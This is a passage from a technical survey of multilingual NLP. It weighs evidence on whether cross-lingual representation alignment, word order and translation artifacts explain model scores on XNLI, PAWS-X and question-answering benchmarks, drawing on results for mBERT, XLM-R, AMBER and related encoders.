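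They used part-of-speech tagging and topic classification, neither of which is one of the three benchmarks. In topic classification, a model decides whether a sentence is about, say, sport or politics. This task is closer to XNLI and PAWS-X because it also gives one label to a whole input.

The combinations that included the sentence loss generally improved retrieval. For Kazakh and English, the sentence loss alone raised the share of searches that returned the translation in the top five results by six percentage points, while the word-piece loss alone lowered it by 67 points. A loss meant to align languages does not always do so. If a study of realignment reports only task scores, readers can't tell whether the realignment failed or whether it worked but didn't change the scores.

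Even where retrieval improved, task scores hardly changed after normal fine-tuning. Topic classification accuracy started at 88% and changed by between −4 and +1 points across the 28 models, with the largest drops coming from the word-piece loss alone. Tagging accuracy started at 72% and changed by between −3 and +4 points.

The changes were larger when the researchers froze the encoder during fine-tuning and trained only the prediction head. The sentence loss alone raised accuracy on topic classification from 72% to between 82% and 87%, depending on the language pair. But XLM-R without realignment reached 88% when they fine-tuned all its weights. Realignment seems to have given the encoder something it can also learn from English examples during ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers normally fine-tune the whole encoder for XNLI, PAWS-X and TyDiQA, so the smaller changes seen with full fine-tuning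 are more relevant to these benchmarks.

To explain the results, Veitsman and colleagues compared the gradients of the losses. A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect a loss, and training uses it to adjust the weights. If the gradients of two losses have a cosine of 1, an adjustment that reduces one loss also reduces the other. At −1, it increases the other loss, and at 0, it has almost no effect. For tagging, most cosines were between −0.10 and 0.10. For topic classification, they ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, and the highest came from models trained with the sentence loss.

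The researchers interpret these figures as a sign that alignment and the tasks often compete. But values near zero fit the simpler explanation that the two goals are largely unrelated. Training for one would then have little effect on the other, as happened after normal fine-tuning.

### Alignment scores for large language models

Research on alignment has since extended to large language models, which produce text instead of only turning it into vectors. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *From Neurons to Semantics*, proposed a score called NeuronXA and used XNLI to check it. The score is based on neurons, individual units inside the model that can be active or inactive for a given piece of text. It takes four steps to compute:

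1. Run 100 English sentences and their translations from FLORES-200 through the model.
2. Record which neurons are active for each word piece.
3. Average these records over each sentence. Later pieces get more weight because these models process text from left to right, so only the later pieces reflect most of the sentence.
4. Count how often a sentence and its translation are each other's closest match, and average the result over the model's layers.

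This is a form of weak alignment, since the search compares English sentences only with sentences in the other language. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned nine open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on XNLI in one language and tested them in others. For each model, they correlated each language's alignment score with the model's XNLI accuracy in that language. The correlation averaged 0.93, compared with 0.84 for MEXA, an earlier score based on ordinary sentence vectors.

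The advantage of using neurons depends on how the score combines the word pieces. When all pieces had equal weight, both methods averaged 0.83. The score also requires access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't compute it for closed models.

The high correlation also doesn't show that NeuronXA measures transfer. Huang and colleagues correlated it with accuracy in each language, which depends on how well the model handles the language as well as on how well the task transfers. NeuronXA also had average correlations of 0.95 to 0.96 with scores on three other benchmarks, covering reading comprehension, school science and general knowledge. The models took these with five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. A measure that predicts so many results equally well may largely reflect how much text in each language the model was trained on.

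### Correlation, cause and measurement

There is good evidence that alignment and XNLI scores correlate across languages, and for some purposes a correlation is enough. A developer who wants to predict which languages a model is likely to do badly in could measure its alignment using 100 translated sentences, which is much cheaper than having professionals translate 5,010 test items. The prediction would be useful whether poor alignment causes the bad results or only accompanies them.

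Showing that better alignment raises scores requires an experiment that changes only alignment. The best evidence of this kind comes from Cao and colleagues, who varied the amount of realignment data. Average XNLI accuracy in languages other than English was 70.8% without realignment data, 71.9% with 10,000 translated sentences per language, 72.9% with 50,000 and 73.6% with 250,000. But more data also meant more training on text in those languages, which might raise accuracy even without better alignment.

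One of the seven combinations Veitsman and colleagues tested effectively serves as a control for this, because it trained the model only to predict hidden words in the same sentences. With the encoder frozen during fine-tuning, this training raised tagging accuracy by 6 to 10 points, more than the sentence loss did. On topic classification it made little difference, while the sentence loss added 10 to 15 points. Exposure to text can therefore explain gains on one task and not on another. None of the XNLI studies in the table of realignment results separates the effect of exposure to text from the effect of alignment.

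To serve as a measure of alignment, a benchmark score would also have to rise and fall with alignment and vary little for other reasons. The results of Cao and colleagues allow a small test of this. The table gives mBERT's accuracy in percent on word retrieval and XNLI before and after realignment.

| Language | Retrieval before | XNLI before | Retrieval after | XNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
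| Greek | 13.9 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 71.4 |
| Bulgarian | 19.5 | 68.7 | 50.7 | 73.4 |
| German | 26.1 | 70.4 | 51.3 | 73.1 |
| French | 28.3 | 73.4 | 48.6 | 74.5 |
| Spanish | 32.5 | 74.5 | 51.0 | 75.5 |

Before realignment, the five languages rank in the same order by XNLI accuracy as by retrieval, so XNLI would have been a good guide to their alignment. Afterwards, the languages are almost equally well aligned, but their XNLI scores still differ by up to 4.1 points, compared with 7.5 before. Alignment may therefore account for nearly half of the original differences between these languages. Using XNLI to measure alignment after realignment would lead to the wrong conclusion that Greek was still much less aligned than French. These figures come from one run, and the retrieval test used parliamentary debates, so alignment on XNLI's more varied text may have been less even.

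Test items that combine two languages should depend more directly on alignment. Efimov and colleagues created such items from XNLI by replacing either the premise or the hypothesis with its English original. Realignment before fine-tuning raised mBERT's average accuracy by 2.8 points on these mixed items, compared with 1.5 on the standard ones. When realignment continued during fine-tuning, the gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points. The gains may have been larger on the mixed items partly because mBERT had more room to improve on them, starting at 62.9% accuracy compared with 67.7% on the standard items. Both sentences in a standard item are in the same language, so the gains there suggest that alignment can matter for XNLI even when the model doesn't have to compare words across languages.

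## Whether paraphrase identification tests word alignment more strictly than inference

A model that matches foreign words to English ones only roughly might still do well on XNLI. It seems less likely to do well on PAWS-X, because the labels there often depend on small differences in who did what. If so, a high PAWS-X score is better evidence of alignment between languages than a high XNLI score.

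### The argument and its weak step

The argument has three steps:

1. A model can guess many XNLI labels from the topic of the sentences, a negation word or the words they share.
2. The sentences in a PAWS-X pair share nearly all their words, so the label depends on which word fills which role.
3. A model that places foreign words only roughly among the English ones should therefore fail on PAWS-X first.

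Suppose a model places the Spanish words "enfermera" (nurse) and "médico" (doctor) near English words for hospital staff but confuses them with each other. It can still detect that "La enfermera está dormida" (the nurse is asleep) contradicts "Todo el personal está despierto" (all the staff are awake). It should have more trouble detecting that "La enfermera llamó al médico" and "El médico llamó a la enfermera" are not paraphrases, because they differ in who called whom.

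Peng, Weir and Weeds (2022) make the point about roles for English in *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders*. They measured overlap as the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In the Wikipedia part of PAWS, overlap averages 84.5% for paraphrases and 85.0% for non-paraphrases. In an older collection of news sentences, it averages 56.0% and 42.6%, so overlap predicts many of the labels there.

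They also tested whether matching phrases helps. Comparing BERT's vectors for whole sentences, without fine-tuning, gave 56.8% accuracy on PAWS, about the same as always answering "not a paraphrase". They then split each sentence into phrases made of a verb and one of its arguments, such as "James ate", and matched the phrases of the two sentences. This raised accuracy to 62.6% on PAWS, but only from 70.4% to 70.6% on the news sentences.

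All this concerns phrases within one language. Artetxe and colleagues come closer to a claim about transfer. They point out that models trained on MultiNLI exploit superficial cues, while finding an answer in a paragraph requires "some degree of structural transfer across languages". But they compare XNLI with question answering, not with paraphrase identification.

The third step is the weak one because both sentences in a standard PAWS-X pair are in the same language. A model can detect that "enfermera" and "médico" have swapped places without having learned which word means "nurse", although it must have learned how Spanish marks the caller and the person called. XNLI may even require more knowledge of word meanings than PAWS-X. To detect that "dormida" and "despierto" conflict, a model must have learned something about both words, since each appears in only one of the sentences.

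### Fine-tuning on shuffled sentences

Rajaee and Monz tested how much each task depends on word order. They shuffled the words of every English training sentence, fine-tuned models on the shuffled sentences and tested them on normal ones. For question answering, they used XQuAD and shuffled the training questions but not the paragraphs. The table gives averages over all languages, including English. XLM-R is the base version.

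| Benchmark | mBERT, normal training | mBERT, shuffled | XLM-R, normal training | XLM-R, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (accuracy) | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| PAWS-X (accuracy) | 81.4 | 55.4 | 85.7 | 55.1 |
| XQuAD (F1) | 64.4 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 70.5 |

On PAWS-X, both models fell to about 54.6%, the score they would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". This was almost inevitable, because shuffling turns both "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" into the same words in random order, so the training pairs no longer contain the information that determines many of the labels. mBERT scored only 57.1% in English, compared with 93.5% after normal training. Since it had not learned the task, it had nothing to transfer, and the drop is not evidence about alignment.

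The small drop on XNLI is more surprising. Rajaee and Monz conclude that the models rely more on surface patterns than on understanding. The drop does show that fine-tuning on XNLI teaches a model little that depends on word order, but a shuffled sentence still contains meaningful words. A person who saw "scary" in one shuffled sentence and "relaxing" in the other could often guess that the sentences conflict, and this wouldn't be a shortcut in the same sense as counting negations. The models had also learned about word order in pretraining, and may have used that knowledge on the normal test sentences.

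In question answering, mBERT may similarly find answers by relying on clusters of words from the question, whatever order they come in. For each question, Rajaee and Monz measured how far the words it shares with the paragraph are from the answer. The average distance was about twice as large in the 20% of questions that mBERT handled worst as in the 20% it handled best, though this doesn't prove that mBERT relies on such clusters.

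These results support the claim that PAWS-X tests word order more strictly than XNLI. They don't support the claim that it tests word alignment more strictly, and may even be evidence against it. If most of what a model learns from XNLI concerns individual words, it can apply this in Greek only if Greek words have vectors like those of their English counterparts, except where it relies on word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

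### Pairs in two languages

A more direct test gives the model one sentence in each of two languages, so that it can't rely on identical words. XNLI, PAWS-X and XQuAD all allow this because they have the same items in every language. Rajaee and Monz fine-tuned models on English data and tested them on every combination of languages, such as an Arabic premise with a Spanish hypothesis. Besides mBERT and XLM-R, they used InfoXLM, an encoder whose pretraining included translated sentence pairs.

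| Benchmark | mBERT, same language | mBERT, mixed | XLM-R, same language | XLM-R, mixed | InfoXLM, same language | InfoXLM, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (accuracy) | 65.7 | 54.5 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 75.4 | 70.3 |
| PAWS-X (accuracy) | 81.4 | 69.2 | 85.7 | 69.2 | 86.2 | 78.0 |
| XQuAD (F1) | 64.4 | 44.2 | 72.0 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 64.5 |

TyDiQA can't provide such a test because each question and the paragraph that answers it exist in only one language. Researchers could translate the questions, but this would introduce the translated text that TyDiQA was designed to avoid. XQuAD is only a rough guide to what would happen, because its questions share several times as many words with the text around the answer as TyDiQA's do.

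XQuAD scores also depended heavily on the language of the question. mBERT and XLM-R did almost as well with English questions as with questions in the paragraph's language. Rajaee and Monz suspect that the models benefit from pretraining on Wikipedia, the source of the SQuAD paragraphs. Fine-tuning also used only English questions, which is another possible reason. Either way, the models could often link an English question to a paragraph in another language, which would be hard without some alignment.

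Equal drops in accuracy on XNLI and PAWS-X aren't equivalent, because XNLI has three labels and PAWS-X has two. It is fairer to compare each score with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which is 33.3% for XNLI and 54.6% for PAWS-X. On mixed pairs, mBERT kept 65% of its advantage over this baseline on XNLI and 54% on PAWS-X. XLM-R kept 77% and 47%, and InfoXLM kept 88% and 74%. PAWS-X therefore appears to be the stricter test on mixed pairs, even though XNLI includes languages that models handle badly, such as Swahili and Urdu.

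The difference depends on the languages. Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) had already run mixed-language tests with mBERT in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, and published its accuracy for every language combination. Their averages over the mixed pairs, 69.4% for PAWS-X and 53.8% for XNLI, are close to those of Rajaee and Monz. The benchmarks share five languages: English, French, German, Spanish and Chinese. The table compares pairs of European languages with pairs of Chinese and a European language. For the pairs with Chinese, the same-language score is halfway between the Chinese score and the European average.

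| Languages in the pair | Benchmark | Same language | Mixed | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two European languages | XNLI | 75.3 | 68.4 | 84% |
| Two European languages | PAWS-X | 88.8 | 83.3 | 84% |
| Chinese and a European language | XNLI | 72.3 | 61.5 | 72% |
| Chinese and a European language | PAWS-X | 83.9 | 64.6 | 34% |

Mixing European languages did equal harm on both benchmarks. With Chinese, mBERT lost two thirds of its advantage on PAWS-X but just over a quarter on XNLI. This would be expected if PAWS-X tests word alignment more strictly than XNLI and mBERT matches Chinese and European words only roughly. Names may explain part of the difference. PAWS-X sentences contain many names of people and places, which are often spelled the same in English, French, German and Spanish. A model can match these names across those languages without any alignment, but not when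 one sentence has them in Chinese characters.

### Entailments and paraphrases that models reject

Rajaee and Monz also broke down the accuracy by label. They grouped neutral and contradictory items together.

| Correct label | mBERT, same language | mBERT, mixed | XLM-R, same language | XLM-R, mixed | InfoXLM, same language | InfoXLM, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 61.3 | 22.3 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 63.5 | 50.8 |
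| Neutral or contradiction | 67.3 | 70.5 | 79.7 | 75.4 | 81.3 | 79.9 |
| Paraphrase | 81.4 | 45.7 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 87.9 | 74.2 |
| Not a paraphrase | 82.9 | 88.3 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 81.1 |

mBERT recognised only 22.3% of entailments in mixed pairs, which is less than random guessing would achieve. For pairs with one Swahili sentence, the figure was 8.3%, compared with 68.1% when both sentences were in Swahili. But its accuracy on the other labels rose slightly. So mBERT was not guessing at random on mixed pairs. It had become much less willing to answer "entailment" or "paraphrase".

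Rajaee and Monz suspect that the overlap bias learned from MultiNLI makes models reject entailment between sentences in different languages, regardless of meaning, because these sentences share few words. They also suggest that models may rely more on whether the languages match than on what the sentences mean.

But a lack of alignment would produce the same pattern. A model that fails to match the Swahili words to the Spanish ones would treat the two sentences as unrelated, and the appropriate label for unrelated sentences is "neutral" or "not a paraphrase". The breakdown by label therefore can't show which explanation is right.

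PAWS-X gives some evidence that the bias is not learned in fine-tuning. In Peng and colleagues' figures, overlap is nearly identical for the two labels, so fine-tuning on the English pairs should not lead a model to associate low overlap with "not a paraphrase". Rajaee and Monz suggest that the bias could come from pretraining, or from shared sequences of two or three words in the training pairs. A simpler possibility is that the model is unfamiliar with low-overlap pairs, since nearly every PAWS pair has high overlap.

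### Whether the format is to blame

If mixed pairs are hard only because they are unfamiliar, training on them should help. Rajaee and Monz fine-tuned mBERT on XNLI training data with the premise in one language and the hypothesis in another, separately for 30 combinations of Arabic, English, German, Greek, Spanish and Turkish. Accuracy on the combination used in training rose in 28 of the 30 cases, and the average change was a gain of 8.7 points. When the two languages switched places, accuracy fell by 12.5 points on average. For example, training with Arabic premises and English hypotheses raised accuracy on that combination from 64.1% to 75.9% but lowered accuracy on English premises with Arabic hypotheses from 56.5% to 39.2%. The average over all languages hardly changed (54.7% compared with 55.3% after English training).

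They conclude that the format of the fine-tuning data doesn't explain the bad results on mixed pairs. The experiment does show that fine-tuning on one language combination doesn't produce a general ability to compare languages. But this fine-tuning may have taught the model new shortcuts. If every hypothesis in training is in English, the model can learn to rely on English cues, such as "nobody" for contradiction, which are missing when the hypothesis is in Arabic. Training on many combinations at once would make such shortcuts less useful.

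Huang, Ahmad and colleagues took a different approach, using only English data. They treated the difference between the vectors of an English word and its translation as noise and trained mBERT to give the same answer despite noise. In one version they added small random changes to the vectors during fine-tuning. In another they made extra training pairs by replacing words with English synonyms. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

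| Fine-tuning of mBERT | PAWS-X, same language | PAWS-X, mixed | XNLI, same language | XNLI, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 53.8 |
| With random changes | 85.5 | 75.2 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| With synonyms | 85.4 | 76.5 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Putting synonyms in the fine-tuning pairs raised accuracy by seven points on PAWS-X pairs whose sentences were in different languages, although the model saw only English in fine-tuning. For pairs of Chinese and a European language, average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 74.0%. The model must already have had much of the information it needed to match the words, but ordinary fine-tuning had not trained it to use that information. On the original PAWS pairs, it can rely on identical words. When one sentence has "large" and the other "big", it has to learn that similar vectors also count as a match, and this may help it match words across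 languages.

The results suggest that low scores on mixed-language pairs make alignment look worse than it is. Training with synonyms removed about a third of the gap in scores between same-language and mixed-language pairs on PAWS-X, and a sixth on XNLI. The rest of the gap could be due to poor alignment or to the format still being unfamiliar.

InfoXLM's smaller losses are equally ambiguous. One of its pretraining objectives brings the vectors of translated sentences together, which should have improved alignment. But another, translation language modelling, joins a sentence to its translation and has the model predict hidden words in both, so InfoXLM had already been trained on input in two languages. Its advantage was mostly in pairs with English, which linked the other languages in its translated data. LaBSE lost only 0.9 points on paraphrases across languages in the test by Fedorova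 and Musatow. It never receives two languages in one input, so its result is better evidence that good alignment makes mixed pairs easier.

### Gains from alignment training

Another way to compare the benchmarks is to train a model to link individual words across languages and see which score rises more. If PAWS-X is the stricter test of word alignment, its score should rise more than XNLI's.

Hu, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Alignment Objectives for Multilingual Bidirectional Encoders*, made this comparison with AMBER, an encoder of the same design as mBERT. They added three objectives to ordinary pretraining, one after another. The first was translation language modelling. The second was for words and used attention, the weights that determine how much each word's vector draws on every other word. When the model reads a sentence x joined to its translation y, the word loss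 is

L = 1 − (1/H) · Σ tr( A(y→x) · A(x→y) ) / min(|x|, |y|)

Here A(y→x) contains the attention weights from each word of y to each word of x, A(x→y) contains those in the other direction, and |x| and |y| are the sentence lengths. The trace, tr, multiplies the two weights between each word of x and each word of y, then adds up the products. The sum runs over the model's H sets of attention weights. The loss is low when "dog" attends mainly to "perro" and "perro" mainly to "dog". The third objective trained the model to pick out a sentence's translation from among other sentences in the batch.

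AMBER's total gain was 3.9 points on XNLI, averaged over 15 languages, and 2.1 on PAWS-X, averaged over the five languages in which the researchers tested it. The larger gain on XNLI seems to contradict the claim that paraphrase identification is the stricter test, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. The table therefore adds the XNLI average for the same five languages: English, French, German, Spanish and Chinese.

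| Pretraining objectives | PAWS-X, five languages | XNLI, same five | XNLI, all 15 | Sentence retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words only | 87.1 | 75.1 | 67.7 | 52.6 |
| + translation language modelling | 87.7 | 77.0 | 70.9 | 68.2 |
| + word alignment | 89.0 | 77.0 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| + sentence alignment | 89.2 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 87.9 |

In the same five languages, the total gain was 2.1 points on PAWS-X and 1.7 on XNLI. XNLI's larger overall gain comes from languages that PAWS-X lacks, with half of it from Thai, Swahili and Turkish, which gained between 9 and 11 points each. A benchmark limited to well-resourced languages can't measure such improvements, however strict its items are.

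Across the five languages, the word objective added an average of 1.3 points on PAWS-X and nothing on XNLI. On PAWS-X, scores in the four languages other than English rose by 1.3 (German) to 2.4 points (Chinese), while English fell by 0.3. On XNLI, scores rose slightly in two of those four languages and fell in the other two. This result would be expected if PAWS-X tests word alignment more strictly than XNLI, though the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs.

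The sentence objective raised the retrieval average by 19.1 points but changed each of the other averages by no more than 0.3, so neither benchmark is a good measure of how well a model aligns whole sentences.

Another explanation for the gain from the word objective is that the model may have become better at comparing two sentences word by word, rather than at relating Chinese words to English ones. The objective trains the model to link each word with its counterpart in a second sentence within the same input. A PAWS-X pair requires the same skill, except that both sentences are in one language. Hu, Johnson and colleagues measured sentence retrieval, which the word objective raised by only 0.6 points. They did not measure word retrieval, so it is unclear how much the alignment of words improved.

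Results from a second model support the same conclusion but are less complete. In *Improving Pretrained Cross-Lingual Language Models via Self-Labeled Word Alignment*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained the base version of XLM-R further on translated sentences. The model first estimated which words in a sentence and its translation correspond. The researchers then hid some of the words, and the model had to locate their counterparts in the other language. The resulting model, XLM-Align, matched corresponding words with an average error rate of 21.1% on four language pairs, compared with 22.6% for XLM-R. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on XNLI and 1.9 on PAWS-X, and TyDiQA F1 rose by 6.7 points.

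The gains include the effects of extra training and of translation language modelling. To separate them, Chi and colleagues repeated the training with fewer steps and smaller batches, first with both the word objective and translation language modelling, then with each removed in turn. On XNLI, the model scored 75.2% with both, 75.1% without the word objective and 74.4% without translation language modelling. So the word objective added almost nothing to XNLI scores, as with AMBER. The comparison didn't include PAWS-X or TyDiQA, so the word objective's share of the gains on those two is unknown. On MLQA, another question-answering benchmark, it added 0.9 points.

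XNLI accuracy can depend on word alignment. *Machine-Created Universal Language for Cross-lingual Transfer* (2023) describes a method that replaces words in all languages with a shared set of artificial words, and is meant to give a word and its translations the same replacement. When the researchers removed the training objectives that align words, alignment became very poor and XNLI accuracy fell significantly. In that system, alignment determines which artificial words represent the sentence, so poor alignment is bound to reduce accuracy. An encoder such as XLM-R may already align common words well enough for XNLI, in which case further improvement has little effect.

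Several other papers report gains on only one of the two benchmarks or combine their objectives. *On Learning Universal Representations Across Languages* (2020) used word and sentence objectives together and raised PAWS-X accuracy from 90.1% to 92.2% with translated training data, but English accuracy also rose by 1.2 points. In *InfoXLM* (2020), translation language modelling helped more on XNLI, while the sentence objective helped more on MLQA. More recently, Veitsman and colleagues separated word-piece and sentence objectives, but tested them on tagging and topic classification. AMBER is therefore more informative on this question, although it is six years old and much smaller than current models.

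### Evidence that PAWS-X depends on word order

PAWS-X scores can also rise without training that links individual words across languages. *English Contrastive Learning Can Learn Universal Cross-lingual Sentence Embeddings* (2022) reports 88.1% for a model trained further on English sentences alone, against 86.4% for XLM-R. This training may still have improved alignment indirectly, as the paper's title suggests.

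*XeroAlign* (Gritta and Iacobacci, 2021) fine-tuned XLM-R on the English PAWS pairs while moving each pair's vector closer to that of its machine translation. Average accuracy rose from 88.3% to 91.2% for XLM-R large and from 81.7% to 87.0% for XLM-R base. The classifier uses this same vector to choose a label, so the training effectively pushes the model to give a translated pair the same label as the English one. In this respect it resembles translate-train, which scored 90.1%. The gain is therefore weak evidence about whether individual words became better aligned, and there is no XNLI result for comparison.

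In one of their further experiments, using only Japanese translations raised accuracy in Korean from 81.6% to 87.4%, about as much as using Korean translations did (87.1%). The Japanese data can't have taught the model the meanings of Korean words, but it may have taught the model to recognise roles when the verb comes last, as it does in both languages. This can't be the full explanation, because Chinese translations raised the Korean score to 86.2%, and Chinese usually puts the verb in the middle. The model may have learned more generally not to rely on English word order. Each figure comes from a single run.

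Huang, Ahmad and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind without translations. They made extra English training pairs by occasionally swapping neighbouring words. On PAWS-X, mBERT's accuracy rose by 2.5 points in Korean, 1.6 in Chinese and 1.2 in Japanese, and changed by less than a point in the four European languages. Some of the loss in the Asian languages therefore seems to come from the model's learned reliance on English word order.

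PAWS-X tests word order and roles more strictly than XNLI does. A model trained on shuffled sentences can do almost as well on XNLI, but it can't learn PAWS-X that way. Whether PAWS-X is also a stricter test of alignment between languages remains unproven. AMBER's results suggest that it is, but the gain may come from better comparison of two sentences in one language. The evidence is stronger for mixed pairs in different scripts, such as a Chinese sentence with a German one, where mBERT's score fell far more on PAWS-X than on XNLI. But training with English synonyms recovered nearly half of the loss, so researchers using such pairs to measure alignment should first teach the model to match words that aren't identical.

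## How translation changes the scores

XLM-R scores about nine points lower on XNLI in other languages than in English. The items in those languages are translated from English, and this accounts for part of the gap. A translator can remove a cue that the model relies on or change what a sentence means, and both lower the score. Translated text also tends to resemble English, which may raise the score.

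### How separate translation removes a cue

XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so the same English word could end up as two different words. Here is an invented example:

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Content words of the hypothesis found in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The woman parked her car outside the bank. | A woman parked a car. | 3 of 3 |
| Spanish | La mujer aparcó su coche delante del banco. | Una mujer estacionó un automóvil. | 1 of 3 |

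Both translations are correct ("aparcó" and "estacionó" both mean "parked", and "coche" and "automóvil" both mean "car"), and the premise still entails the hypothesis. But a model that learned from MultiNLI to associate high word overlap with entailment may predict "neutral" because the overlap is now lower.

Artetxe and colleagues found that XLM-R, fine-tuned on the original English data, answered "entailment" for 32.4% of the English items in the XNLI development set but only 27.0% of the items in other languages. A third of the items are entailments, so even if all those answers were right, XLM-R missed almost a fifth of the entailments outside English. It answered "neutral" more often in other languages, for 37.8% of items compared with 33.2% in English.

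The researchers then corrected this bias without any further training on text. To the classifier's score z(c) for each label c, they added a constant b(c), so that

answer = the label with the highest z(c) + b(c)

and set the constants for each language so that every label came up a third of the time. XLM-R's average accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.4%, although its vectors were exactly the same as before. The researchers call this "a form of cheating", because it uses the label proportions of the items being scored. It is still informative, because it shows that the model had ranked many items sensibly and lost points only by setting the bar for "entailment" too high.

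Loss of overlap fits XLM-R's predictions better than mistranslations or poor alignment, which could also make a model answer "neutral" too often. Those two problems should also have made the model predict fewer contradictions, but XLM-R predicted slightly more of them outside English (35.2%, compared with 34.4% in English).

A later experiment on translate-test also supports the overlap explanation. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, adapted NLLB, Meta's translation system for about 200 languages, to text like that in the benchmark. An English model scored 80.8% on XNLI when the adapted system translated each sentence separately, and 83.8% when a version of it translated the premise and hypothesis together. Translating them together means that "coche" in one sentence and "automóvil" in the other can both become "car".

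### Fine-tuning on translated text

If the mismatch between original and translated text lowers scores, fine-tuning on translated text should raise them. Artetxe and colleagues made four new versions of the MultiNLI training data by machine-translating it into Spanish and Finnish, then translating each version back into English. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy in percent on the XNLI development set, averaged over five runs.

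| Text used for fine-tuning | English | Mean of the other 14 | Difference | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.4 | 80.4 | 10.0 | 81.0 |
| English, translated via Spanish | 90.2 | 82.6 | 7.6 | 83.1 |
| English, translated via Finnish | 89.5 | 82.7 | 6.8 | 83.2 |
| Spanish | 89.9 | 82.4 | 7.5 | 82.9 |
| Finnish | 90.2 | 82.9 | 7.3 | 83.4 |

The highest average came from translating English into Finnish and back, though Finnish is not an XNLI language. Translating English into Spanish and back can't have taught the model anything about Urdu, yet accuracy in Urdu rose from 74.5% to 77.1%. Extra variety can't explain the gains either, because each translated version replaced the original data instead of adding to it, and a premise that appeared several times had the same translation each time.

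The effect was larger for translate-test, where the test items have been translated twice, first by professionals and then by a machine into English. The English encoder RoBERTa averaged 77.7% after fine-tuning on original English and 82.3% after fine-tuning on English translated via Finnish. On the same items, XLM-R scored 77.9% after fine-tuning on original English and 80.5% after fine-tuning on Finnish, so training on original text hurt its score more than training in a language other than that of the test.

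To find out what the models had learned, the researchers ran them on English stress tests. Two of the tests try to distract the model, one with word overlap and the other with negation words. Two others require it to recognise antonyms and to reason about numbers, respectively.

| Test | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, via Finnish | XLM-R, original | XLM-R, Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 64.9 | 80.6 | 67.3 | 77.8 |
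| Negation | 59.1 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 68.5 |
| Antonyms | 72.9 | 56.6 | 78.4 | 64.3 |
| Numbers | 65.7 | 57.2 | 56.8 | 50.3 |

Models fine-tuned on translated text relied less on overlap and negation, as expected if translation had weakened those cues in the training data. They were also much worse at antonyms, perhaps because machine translation blurs small differences in meaning between words. A model can therefore gain two points on XNLI while getting worse at part of what the benchmark is meant to test.

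Translation changes the style of a text as well as the overlap between paired sentences. *Synergy with Translation Artifacts for Training and Inference in Multilingual Tasks* (Oh, Ko and Yun, 2022) reports results on Amazon reviews, where the model reads a single text, so overlap between sentences plays no part. On original reviews, mBERT scored 62.0% after training on original reviews and 60.4% after training on back-translated ones. On reviews machine-translated into English, back-translated training data was slightly better (56.8%, compared with 56.2%). That gain is only 0.6 points, so matching the style of the training and test text probably matters less on XNLI than the loss of overlap.

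Artetxe and colleagues found weaker effects in question answering. At best, translated training data raised XLM-R's zero-shot F1 from 79.0 to 79.5 on XQuAD and from 72.7 to 72.9 on MLQA. XQuAD's translators saw the question and the paragraph together, and MLQA's saw the question with the sentence containing the answer, so they could translate a shared word the same way in both. TyDiQA's test questions don't have this problem because they weren't translated.

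### A test set written in Spanish

All of these gains were on translated test items. To check whether they extend to original text, Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers write 2,490 inference pairs in Spanish, using premises from five websites, including a newspaper, an economics forum and a celebrity magazine. Professional translators then translated the pairs into English. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy.

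| Text used for fine-tuning | XNLI, English (original) | XNLI, Spanish (translated) | New set, Spanish (original) | New set, English (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| English, translated via Spanish | 90.3 | 87.1 | 81.4 | 78.6 |
| Spanish | 90.2 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Finnish | 90.4 | 87.1 | 81.1 | 78.3 |

Fine-tuning on translated text raised scores on both translated sets but made no clear difference on the original Spanish, where scores changed by about as much as they vary between runs (0.3 points).

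The first row is even more telling. A model fine-tuned only on English did 3.5 points better in Spanish than in English once the Spanish was original and the English was translated. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose that leaving English costs L points and translation costs T points, and that both costs are the same in the two datasets. Then

XNLI: L + T = 90.5 − 85.5 = 5.0

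New set: T − L = 81.0 − 77.5 = 3.5

which gives T = 4.25 and L = 0.75. On these assumptions, translation accounts for most of XNLI's gap between English and Spanish. With English translated via Spanish as the training data, the same calculation gives T = 3.0, so this training removes only part of the loss. The rest may come from meaning that the translators changed or left out.

Spanish is an easy case because XLM-R handles it well. In Swahili, XLM-R was 17.6 points below its English score after fine-tuning on original English and 13.7 points below after fine-tuning on Finnish. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that researchers had overestimated the transfer gap on XNLI. The table of training versions supports this, since about a quarter to a third of the gap disappears, but most of it remains.

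### Why translate-train works

Artetxe and colleagues infer that translate-train helps mainly because the model trains on translated text, whatever its language. Researchers usually assume that it helps because the model practises in the target language. But XLM-R fine-tuned on Finnish alone averaged 82.4% on the XNLI test set, exactly what Conneau and colleagues had reported for XLM-R fine-tuned on translations into all the XNLI languages.

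That is probably too strong for languages a model knows less well. Heredia and colleagues compared translate-train with zero-shot transfer in Basque, on a translated test set that professionals had corrected and on their own 621 native-written pairs. The table gives the gain from translate-train in percentage points. IXAmBERT is an encoder for Basque, Spanish and English.

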